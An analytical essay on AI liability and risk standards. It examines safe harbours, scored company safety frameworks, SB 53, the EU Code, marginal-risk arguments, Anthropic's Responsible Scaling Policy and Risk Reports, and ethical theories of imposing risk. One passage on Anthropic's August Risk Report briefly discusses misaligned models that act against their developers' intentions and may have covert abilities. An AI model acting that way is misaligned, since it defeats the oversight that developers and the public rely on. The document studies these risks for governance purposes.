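The main danger of a safe harbour is that courts can no longer rule that a whole industry has been too slow to adopt precautions. Suppose a statute gives immunity to any developer that uses safety package A, and criminals then find a way around A, which makes package B worth its cost. A developer under strict liability would buy B at once, but a developer with immunity would not reduce its liability by doing so.

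The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a frontier developer's policy blueprint that proposes liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour. The institute thinks the blueprint's other obligations depend on this liability to have consequences. But the blueprint states liability only as a principle, without a workable standard.

### How good the companies' own frameworks are

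A standard based on practice can be no better than the practices available to copy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which adapt risk management methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them with safeguards, and governs its own decisions. Each area counts for a quarter of the total score, and the criteria within an area have different weights.

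The researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%. Firm promises scored higher than statements that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The study also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision among the twelve companies for each criterion.

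| Area | Median | Highest single company | Best provisions combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governing decisions | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

A framework combining the best existing provisions would score three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything. They could improve most in governance, by copying the risk officers, internal auditors and board committees that banks and nuclear operators have long had. In risk analysis, even the best provisions together score only 39%, perhaps because good methods for frontier AI don't exist yet.

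The companies did especially badly at stating how much risk they would accept. Meta scored highest of the twelve, at 22%. Some companies describe the outcomes they want to prevent, such as xAI's figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. But none combines a severity with a probability or documents how it decided what to accept. Nor does any company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which attackers may get past them. A developer could copy the best provision on every point and still not know whether a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million theft was too high.

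Safeguards against losing control of a model were also weak. The median score was 6% for methods of showing that a model is safe when other safeguards might not hold, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Even best practice may give little protection against this danger.

The low scores don't prove that the companies are negligent. The study calls its criteria an aspirational benchmark, not a description of current or achievable industry practice. It assessed documents rather than conduct, and a company may do more than it publishes, or less, as when xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised in its framework. A written process can score well even if it works badly. SaferAI also helped G42, the company in third place, write its framework.

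The combined score of 54% is a fairer standard, since some company has already published each provision behind it, but nobody has shown that one company could carry out all of them together. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from outside the five leading developers, and a company with a less capable model may find it easier to make ambitious promises. Such companies may not count as providers of the most advanced models under the EU Code, in which case their methods wouldn't help to define best practice there.

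Two companies dropped commitments from their frameworks during the study, which shows that practice can get worse. xAI's February 2025 version committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the August version did not. Anthropic's 2026 revision, which came too late to affect its score, dropped the promise to pause development unilaterally, although Anthropic explained its changes.

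### How SB 53 turns practice into duty

In the findings of California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*), the legislature noted that major developers had already made publishing a safety framework "an industry best practice" but that not all of them reported consistently. The law therefore requires every large frontier developer to publish one.

The law is much less strict about what the framework contains. A developer must describe how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't specify which practices have achieved consensus or require the developer to adopt any. In the invented case, a developer could say there is no consensus on package B because only one of its rivals has bought it.

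OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet SB 53 and the EU Code, covers standards and best practice in one short paragraph. The paragraph says that OpenAI's approach is informed by the NIST framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and draws on "industry best practices", but it doesn't name those practices.

The promises in a developer's own framework have more force, because breaking one can cost the developer up to $1 million, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The developer can remove a promise, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

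An earlier draft of California's law would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a State Assembly analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law only requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties to assess risks and safeguards. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found a similar pattern across states, where the most ambitious bills failed and modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

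Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies turn the best industry practices into formal standards with minimum safety measures. An agency could then require package B once one company had shown that it worked, without waiting for the others to agree. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), instead provides for licensed independent organisations to assess whether a very large developer's framework and mitigations are adequate. This goes further than the audits in the California draft, because a developer can fully comply with a framework that is too weak.

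### The White House accord

Six companies voluntarily agreed to outside audits on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to check them, an independent auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency.

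The accord also doesn't say what the auditors must test, and Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it names no common auditor or testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They know the technology better than anyone else, but they would write the rules for judging themselves. A group that needs everyone's agreement may also settle for what its least careful member already does.

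On 3 December, US officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set a timetable. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees will aim to meet by then to review compliance.

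An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has finished the standards for the audit. The audit's usefulness also depends on those standards. If the developer in the invented case wrote a minimum standard that required only package A, an honest auditor would confirm that A was in place and working, and the developer would pass. The auditor would need a standard that the developer hadn't written to object that it should have bought B as well.

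## Comparison with rival developers and existing models

Matching best practice means matching rivals' methods. A developer can also compare risks and argue that its model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The risk a model adds to that from other available systems is its marginal risk. If the yearly chance of some harm is R with the model on the market and R₀ without it, the marginal risk is R − R₀. A model that explains how to pick a lock has a marginal risk close to zero, because anyone can find the same instructions with a search engine.

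### The invented case with a dangerous rival

So far, the developer's model has been the only source of danger in the invented case. Suppose instead that existing models already make the $500 million loss 3% likely each year. Releasing the new model without safeguards raises the chance to 4%. Package A makes the new model much harder to misuse, but a criminal who gives up on it can turn to the existing models, so the chance can't fall below 3%.

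| What the developer does | Yearly chance if its model were the only one | Yearly chance with existing models | Marginal risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withholds the model | 0% | 3% | None |
| Releases the model unguarded | 4% | 4% | 1 point |
| Adds package A | 1% | 3% at best | None at best |
| Adds packages A and B | 0.4% | 3% at best | None at best |

Package A used to prevent $15 million of expected loss a year. Now it reduces the risk by at most one percentage point, worth $5 million, which is also what it costs. Plain cost-benefit analysis therefore gives the developer no reason to prefer including A over leaving it out, and leaving it out isn't negligent under the Hand formula. ALARP with a disproportion factor of 2 still requires A. Package B now prevents no loss, so no cost test requires it, however large the disproportion factor.

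A limit of 0.5% has different consequences depending on which risk it applies to. If the regulator judges the model as though no others existed, the developer needs both packages, as before. If the limit applies to marginal risk, package A is enough. If it applies to total risk, the developer can't comply even by withholding the model, so a limit on total risk makes sense only for someone with power over all the developers.

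These verdicts depend on the 3% figure, which the developer knows least about because it describes other companies' models. If the true figure were 2%, package A would prevent up to two percentage points, worth $10 million, or twice its cost. A developer that doesn't want to buy A therefore has an incentive to overestimate the figure.

### The argument and its premises

Frontier developers who appeal to marginal risk usually have something larger in mind than one safeguard. Their argument goes roughly like this:

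1. Rival models pose the same risk, or soon will.
2. If this developer held back, the total risk would not fall.
3. By staying at the frontier, the developer can do good that it couldn't do otherwise.
4. A developer may go ahead if the world would be no better off for its holding back.
5. Therefore, it may proceed with weaker mitigations than safety alone would require.

Premise 4 is an ethical claim, while the others are claims of fact that someone could check.

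A rival's model may match a developer's on benchmarks but pose less risk because it has better safeguards or is open only to vetted customers. It also matters how soon rivals will pose the same risk. If the existing models in the invented case were still six months away, a release without safeguards would add $10 million of expected loss in the meantime. The premise that rivals pose the same risk is also in tension with the one about staying at the frontier. A developer that is further ahead may be able to do more good, but it has a weaker claim that others already pose the risk its model poses.

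The claim that restraint would achieve nothing is weakest for a leading developer, because its work speeds up everyone else's. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic accepts in its August 2026 Risk Report that rivals train their models on Claude's outputs, use Claude in their own development and pick up Anthropic's research as it spreads, and that Anthropic's success draws investment into the field. A developer with these effects on its rivals would reduce total risk somewhat by slowing down, though nobody has measured by how much.

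Recent events also show that a single developer can hold back. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, while Anthropic said it had no plans to release its strongest model, called Model 2 (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). But a developer can keep working on a model it withholds from customers. One analyst told Axios that a company that paused releases but kept advancing internally would probably reach human-level AI first. These cases are therefore good evidence that a developer can delay a release, but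 weaker evidence that one would give up its lead.

Being at the frontier has real benefits in some cases. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Public Benefit Report that people defending computer systems used Claude to find more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. But these benefits support weaker mitigations only if stronger ones would be so slow or expensive that the developer would lose its place at the frontier. A company with billions in revenue wouldn't lose its place by spending $5 million on package A, so the good it does there is no reason to leave A out.

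### When every developer reasons this way

Suppose the 3% comes from one rival's model, and the rival could also buy package A for $5 million. Criminals use whichever model helps them most. If both developers install A, criminals will have only guarded models to use, and the chance of the loss will fall to 1%.

| | Rival's model is unguarded | Rival adds package A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's model is unguarded | 4% chance; total cost $20 million | 4% chance; total cost $25 million |
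| Developer adds package A | 3% chance; total cost $20 million | 1% chance; total cost $15 million |

Total cost means the expected loss plus what the two companies spend on safeguards. Starting from no safeguards, neither company can lower this total by acting alone. The developer's A reduces the expected loss by exactly what it costs, and the rival's A doesn't reduce it at all because criminals would use the newer model anyway. Each company can truthfully report that acting alone would do no good, but together they could cut the chance of the loss by three-quarters and leave society $5 million a year better off.

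The developer's decision changes if its rival might follow. Once the developer has A, the rival's A prevents another $10 million of expected loss for $5 million. Since going first costs society nothing on balance, any chance that the rival will follow makes it worthwhile. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether restraint influences other companies, and people who argue from marginal risk tend to assume it doesn't. The companies' private incentives are worse because they pay for the safeguards. Unless courts also make them pay for the loss, each saves money by leaving A out, whatever the other does.

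Judging each model by the risk it adds also lets total risk rise gradually, as any per-model limit does, because earlier releases become part of the baseline for each new one. One remedy is to fix the date of the baseline. Anthropic does this in one of its capability thresholds, which covers models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, so later models, including rivals', can't raise the baseline.

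### Anthropic's old commitment

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the best-known case of a developer moving from an absolute standard to one that takes rivals into account. The first version, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the mitigations each required to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. That structure lasted through version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025.

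Anthropic's commitment was never quite unconditional. A footnote in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the later rewrite, points to language of this kind. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself irrevocably.

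Anthropic replaced its old policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. One of the three reasons it gave in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) was that capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A slower laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

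The political climate had also turned against regulation. Some of the mitigations for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND has said that meeting its highest standard for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its later levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

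These reasons rest on a collective action problem, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes in its introduction. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong mitigations, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. That is candid, but it means Anthropic gave up a commitment because of a situation it only expected.

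### Company plans and industry recommendations

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has separated what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It lists Anthropic's plan for each of four capability thresholds beside a more ambitious recommendation for all frontier developers. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't.

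The gap between Anthropic's plans and the recommendations for the industry varies a lot by risk. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its current protections and expects these to satisfy the recommendation. It also expects to satisfy the recommendation on models that might sabotage the organisations that rely on them. It makes no such forecast for models that could help design new weapons, or for models that could take over AI research.

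The gap between the industry recommendation and Anthropic's own plan is widest for the last of these. The recommendation is that a developer show that even users backed by the most powerful states, and its own employees up to the chief executive, couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe much more easily than before. Anthropic could carry out its own plan in full and still be unable to stop a state from stealing the model. The plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and get better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.

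The industry recommendations require a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, not a particular set of controls. Like a safety case, this has the advantage of letting a developer use whatever methods work. But Anthropic doesn't specify what probability the argument must establish or how to decide whether it is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to judge, but until they exist, it judges its own arguments. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that the policy's central principle is trust, because the test is flexible and the company can change the policy at any time.

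### When marginal risk decides the matter

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the risks remaining after its mitigations and explains whether the benefits justify them. Previously, the standard was whether the required safeguards were in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, normally approve the report.

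The policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that Anthropic's own risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and justifies going ahead partly with such an analysis, it must also publish how its models and mitigations compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, the expected benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

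If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the report also needs explicit approval from the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. Requiring their approval is sensible, because people running a company are badly placed to judge whether competition excuses the risks they take. But the requirement applies only after Anthropic admits relying on its rivals' behaviour. An executive who rates the overall risk as low needs no marginal argument and so avoids the extra approval.

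Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Its first such report, *Risk Report* (2026) for February, defines absolute risk as the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is a good definition because it reveals the problem in the table above. If a developer in the invented case imagined every company copying it, it would compare 4% with 1%, instead of 4% with 3%, and would see that package A was worth buying.

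### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy describes how Anthropic will respond to its competitors' behaviour. Two of its scenarios concern "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Scenario | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
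| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better mitigation, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

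The commitments follow the logic of marginal risk quite closely. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it can't blame its rivals for the danger, so it returns to something like its old standard. If all the other developers are careful, Anthropic's own carelessness would raise the risk, so it must be careful too. In the invented case, this would mean buying package A once the rival had done so.

The appendix doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic wrote the new policy to prepare for that situation, but has promised only its own company plan for it. Promises to match others also have a weakness if everyone makes them. If both companies in the invented case would install A only after the other had, neither would ever install it. Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this gives rivals no assurance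 that it will.

### The Risk Reports of 2026

In February, Anthropic rated the risk in each of its four categories as low or very low. It concluded that its development and deployment so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because they kept the company in a position to do good. It cited benefits including cheap access for nonprofits, making safety practices affordable enough for others to copy, and informing policymakers. It tried to count only its effects beyond those of the industry as a whole, which is the right comparison. It cautioned that it might be speeding up the whole field. It also expected the section on benefits to carry more weight if the risks rose.

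METR (2026), which reviewed the part of the February report on automated research, agreed that the catastrophic risk was very low. Its agreement depended on its own later evaluations and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, so the rating was probably right but Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

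The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has a much longer argument about misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that Anthropic has identified the important threats. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. It also rated the risks from automated research and biological weapons as low, though it was less confident than before about automated research. It again concluded that continuing passed a cost-benefit test.

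These ratings are hard to evaluate because they have no numbers attached and, as thezvi notes, no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". The August report does give figures for new biological weapons, putting the high end of the estimates at a 1 in 50 chance of catastrophe per decade, or 0.2% a year. According to the report, a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. At 0.2%, that is still tens of billions a year. Most of this danger may have nothing to do with Claude, but the figures show that a risk described as "low" can still carry a large expected loss.

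Because Anthropic rated the risks as low, it apparently didn't have to rely on marginal risk in either report, so the stricter approval process remains untested. The Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. An outside opinion would have been useful, because Anthropic was less confident than in earlier reports. Axios reported that the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models' abilities.

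thezvi welcomed the August report for disclosing embarrassing failures that Anthropic could have kept quiet. In one, about 50,000 people working for a contractor had used models without the biological safeguards for almost a year, in 133 million exchanges. But he found several of the safety arguments weak, put the overall risk nearer to medium, and pointed out that Anthropic can't be objective about whether its own existence is worth the risk. He also objected that it still didn't aim to protect its strongest model from theft by states.

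### The dispute over version 3

One of critics' two main complaints about the new policy is that Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his first post on the change, thezvi argues that people had relied on the earlier promises, and that dropping them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future. In the invented case, the developer should install A first only if its rival might follow, and a rival is less likely to follow a company that drops its commitments under pressure.

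The other complaint is that the policy falls short by Anthropic's own account. If the industry recommendations describe what it would take to keep the risk low, a company that does less isn't keeping the risk low. thezvi also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks if Anthropic doesn't meet those recommendations while it is ahead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

Anthropic and its defenders reply that a promise the company can't keep protects nobody. Karnofsky thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake, and prefers ambitious public goals. This argument has some merit, because a company facing an impossible requirement under the old policy would have been tempted to decide that its model hadn't quite crossed the threshold. The new policy at least requires the company to describe the gap openly. Anthropic also credits earlier versions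 of the policy with successes such as better filters for dangerous requests and similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it kept the protections it had already built.

In October, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the new policy among reasons to doubt Anthropic, along with its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including very strict biological filters, the delayed release of a powerful model called Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China (thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement in November criticising the risks Anthropic takes. The Center for AI Safety, which employs Hiscott and Hendrycks, organised the statement.

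Both sides can be right about the facts. Amodei's examples show that Anthropic sometimes makes large sacrifices for safety, which counts against the suspicion that it just uses its rivals as an excuse. They don't show what it would do in a close race, and version 3 is deliberately vague about that. The pause announced on 30 November is better evidence, since the policy's published commitments don't obviously require it. If competitors keep releasing models, how long the pause lasts will be even better evidence.

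### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a narrower rule. If another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements in that area. To do so, it had to confirm rigorously that the release had happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

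In the invented case, these conditions would let the developer drop package B, since B prevents nothing while the rival's model is unguarded. They probably wouldn't let it drop A, which would raise the yearly chance of the loss from 3% to 4%. The clause is stricter than Anthropic's policy in two ways, because it requires a rival to have acted already and sets a floor relative to that rival. The floor could be very low, though. A developer has to do only slightly better than the most careless company in the field, and the next developer could then measure itself against either of them. Anthropic's policy is better in one respect, because it requires some people outside management to agree.

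OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since August 2026. As described in November, its staged safety reviews are an absolute test that makes no allowance for what rivals have released. Competition could still affect what reviewers consider sufficient, and they wouldn't have to announce it, whereas the old clause would have required them to.

### Comparisons in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice also lets a provider compare its model with existing models, but only safe ones. Under Appendix 2 of the safety and security chapter, a provider may treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. It can then release the model without the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires for that risk.

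A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full assessment. There must be no reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. The provider must know enough about its design and safeguards, so in practice the reference is mostly one of the provider's own models or one it can download. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible differences, and must have no new feature or plausible route to harm that would make it more dangerous.

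The unguarded rival in the invented case would not qualify, because a 3% yearly chance of a $500 million loss is good reason to doubt that its risk is acceptable. So a provider can't justify its own risk by pointing to a careless competitor. The comparison saves work when somebody has already judged the same level of risk acceptable. Its main weakness is the exception for older models, some of which never went through an assessment like the Code's.

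Commitment 6 of the Code, on protecting models from theft, comes closer to a true marginal argument. It exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains nothing by stealing a model when a better one is free. This is sound if the downloadable model is better at everything that matters, but "inferior" is hard to apply to a model that is worse in general but better at hacking. The exemption covers only security, so the provider must still prevent its customers from misusing the model.

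Marginal reasoning is easier to justify for downloadable models because nobody can recall them. If the 3% in the invented case comes from a model that criminals already have on their own computers, no agreement between companies will reduce it, and package A is worth at most $5 million. If it comes from a model that a rival runs on its own servers, the rival could install A tomorrow, so the risk is "unavoidable" only for a developer acting alone.

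## Ethical grounds for imposing a risk

Even if a developer can show that its model adds little to the danger from rival models, the people exposed to that extra risk haven't agreed to it. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of when one person may put another at risk, and they disagree most sharply about cases where the person at risk gains nothing from it.

### Two versions of the invented case

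Suppose the developer has installed package A, which leaves a 1% yearly chance of the $500 million theft, and the thieves would empty 5,000 accounts holding $100,000 each. In the "spread" case, they would steal from random accounts in a country of 50 million people, all of whom use the model and gain $2 a year from it. In the "savings-bank" case, they would steal from the 5,000 customers of one small bank. These customers have no access to the model, while 50 million other people use it and gain $2 a year each.

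| With package A in place | Spread case | Savings-bank case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People at risk | 50 million | 5,000 |
| Each one's yearly gain from the model | $2 | Nothing |
| Each one's yearly chance of losing $100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| Each one's expected yearly loss | 10 cents | $1,000 |
| Expected yearly loss in total | $5 million | $5 million |
| Yearly value of package B to each person at risk | 6 cents | $600 |

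The developer passes the cost of any further safeguard on to its users. Package B costs $10 million a year, or 20 cents per user.

### Total expected benefit

Utilitarians add up the expected benefits and harms to everyone and choose the option with the best total. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that all the major kinds of technological risk analysis use one such model, which treats the probability and badness of an outcome as objective quantities.

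On this view the two cases are the same. The model has $100 million of benefits and $5 million of expected losses, so the developer may release it with package A. The developer needn't buy package B, because it costs more than the loss it prevents.

Utilitarians can argue that nobody should mind losing from one decision, because they will gain from others. That is plausible if the losses fall on different people each time. But thieves choose small banks because the banks' defences are weak, so thieves using the next model will probably target the same customers. The users could also pay the customers $1,000 each and still be far better off, but the total is equally good whether or not they do.

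### Rights against being put at risk

If people have a right not to be robbed, it's natural to think they also have a right that nobody make a robbery likely. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small the probability of violating a right must be before imposing that risk is no longer itself a violation. If no probability is small enough, almost everything is forbidden. Judith Jarvis Thomson's example, in her essay *Imposing Risks*, is lighting a gas stove, which exposes the neighbours to a tiny chance of dying in an explosion.

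Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder accepts that a right against all such risks would drastically restrict everyone's freedom, but adds that an ethics based on rights can't treat imposing risks as harmless. Such an ethics needs criteria for telling when imposing a risk violates other people's rights.

According to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, nobody has proposed a credible way to derive a cut-off, a probability below which the right not to be exposed to risk doesn't apply. The article also calls it implausible to set a cut-off without considering benefits. For example, a cut-off for the risk to pedestrians would treat an ambulance driver responding to a heart attack the same as a teenager racing for fun if both posed the same risk.

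If a regulator nevertheless set the cut-off for losing one's savings at 1 in 100,000 a year, Package A would be more than enough in the spread case. In the savings-bank case, both packages together would still fail, because each customer would face a 1 in 250 chance. The cut-off works like a fixed limit on risk, except that it applies to the person most exposed rather than to the model as a whole.

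Nozick also considered letting people impose risks freely as long as they compensate anyone they harm. He objected that people would live in fear, and that those who escaped harm would get nothing for that fear. He therefore argued that a society may ban some risky acts if it compensates people whom the ban disadvantages, such as a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive. He had in mind people who lose an ordinary activity that nearly everyone else enjoys. Few people release frontier models, so a developer whose release is blocked would have a weaker claim to compensation.

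A person can also waive a right by consenting. Users who accept a model's terms of service have arguably consented to some risks, if the terms describe them. The savings bank's customers have not consented, and the developer probably couldn't identify them in advance to ask. If it did ask everyone, a single refusal would block the release, and the problem of paralysis would return. Banking online might count as tacit consent to the risk of cyberattacks, but that consent is weak because the only way to refuse is to keep one's savings in cash.

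### Justifying the risk to each person

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) sets out a view known as contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Each person objects on their own behalf, so 50 million gains of $2 don't combine to outweigh one person's ruin.

A contractualist has to decide whether to consider people's objections before or after the outcome is known. After a theft, 5,000 people have each lost $100,000 so that others could gain $2 a year, which would seem unjustifiable with either package. But judged this way, driving and flying would seem unjustifiable too, because every year some people die so that others can arrive sooner. Scanlon argued in 1998 that a low probability doesn't weaken the victim's complaint but does affect how much care other people must take. This leads back to something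 like reasonable care, but it doesn't settle whether careful people would buy package B.

Johann Frick argues in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) for judging a risk by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. A parent could reasonably prefer the second vaccine for their own child, so choosing it seems justifiable to everyone, even though about 1,000 children will die and will have, judged afterwards, a much stronger complaint than children with a paralysed leg would.

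The spread case is easy to justify if it is judged beforehand. Each person gains $2 and loses 10 cents on average. Package B would cost each person 20 cents for 6 cents' worth of protection, so the developer can justify to each of them the decision to leave it out.

In the savings-bank case, each customer loses $1,000 a year on average, and no user has more than $2 at stake. Comparing individual objections one at a time favors the customers, so the developer must withhold the model, even with both packages, which still leave each customer with an expected loss of $400. If the developer releases the model anyway, the same comparison requires package B, which is worth $600 to each customer and costs each user 20 cents. It also requires package C, which costs $100 million a year and cuts the chance of the theft from 0.4% to 0.39%, because that reduction is worth $10 to each customer and costs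 each user $2. Spending $100 million to prevent $50,000 of expected loss is hard to defend, so a contractualist probably has to admit that total costs and benefits matter to some extent.

Judging a risk beforehand also makes the verdict depend on what the developer knows. Frick discusses a lottery that picks one person for a deadly medical experiment. Before the draw, the lottery might improve everyone's prospects, but nobody could justify the experiment to the person picked. Frick therefore requires a plan to be justifiable at each stage, not only at the start. If the developer in the spread case later learns which 5,000 accounts the thieves have chosen, its situation becomes much closer to the savings-bank case, and it has to act. A developer that never investigates can keep describing everyone's risk as one in a million, so a regulator using this test would have to require developers to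 find out who is most exposed.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own proposal, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. He makes an exception when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each also gets to drive. The exception permits ordinary activities that an absolute right would rule out, without letting one person's gains offset another's losses.

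The spread case passes with package A alone, because everyone at risk also gains. The savings-bank case fails with either A or B, because better safeguards reduce the customers' risk but give them nothing in return for the risk that remains. The developer could offer them fraud protection worth more than $1,000 a year to each customer, which would cost users a little over 10 cents each. This would be cheaper than package B and, unlike B, would leave the customers better off than if the model didn't exist.

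How well Hansson's rule works depends on how widely one draws the system. A developer could say that its customers already benefit because AI makes the whole economy richer and improves their medicines. If the system is drawn widely enough, almost any risk can be counted as part of a beneficial exchange. For the rule to remain meaningful, someone has to show that the particular people exposed to the risk receive the benefits, and that they don't bear far more of the risk than others who benefit equally.

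That is a difficult requirement for frontier AI. A developer sells its models worldwide, but hospitals and banks in poorer countries may be least able to afford defences against the attacks those models make possible. Some regulators already take unequal exposure into account. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits on the risk they pose to places where vulnerable people gather, such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

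### When the harm is irreversible

All these theories have trouble with an irreversible catastrophe. Under a total-benefit view, as in a cost test, a tiny probability of human extinction can determine the result. After such a catastrophe, Hansson's exchange would have no later round in which the people exposed could receive their share. An individual judging the risk beforehand considers only their own chance of dying, which is the same whether or not everyone else would die too.

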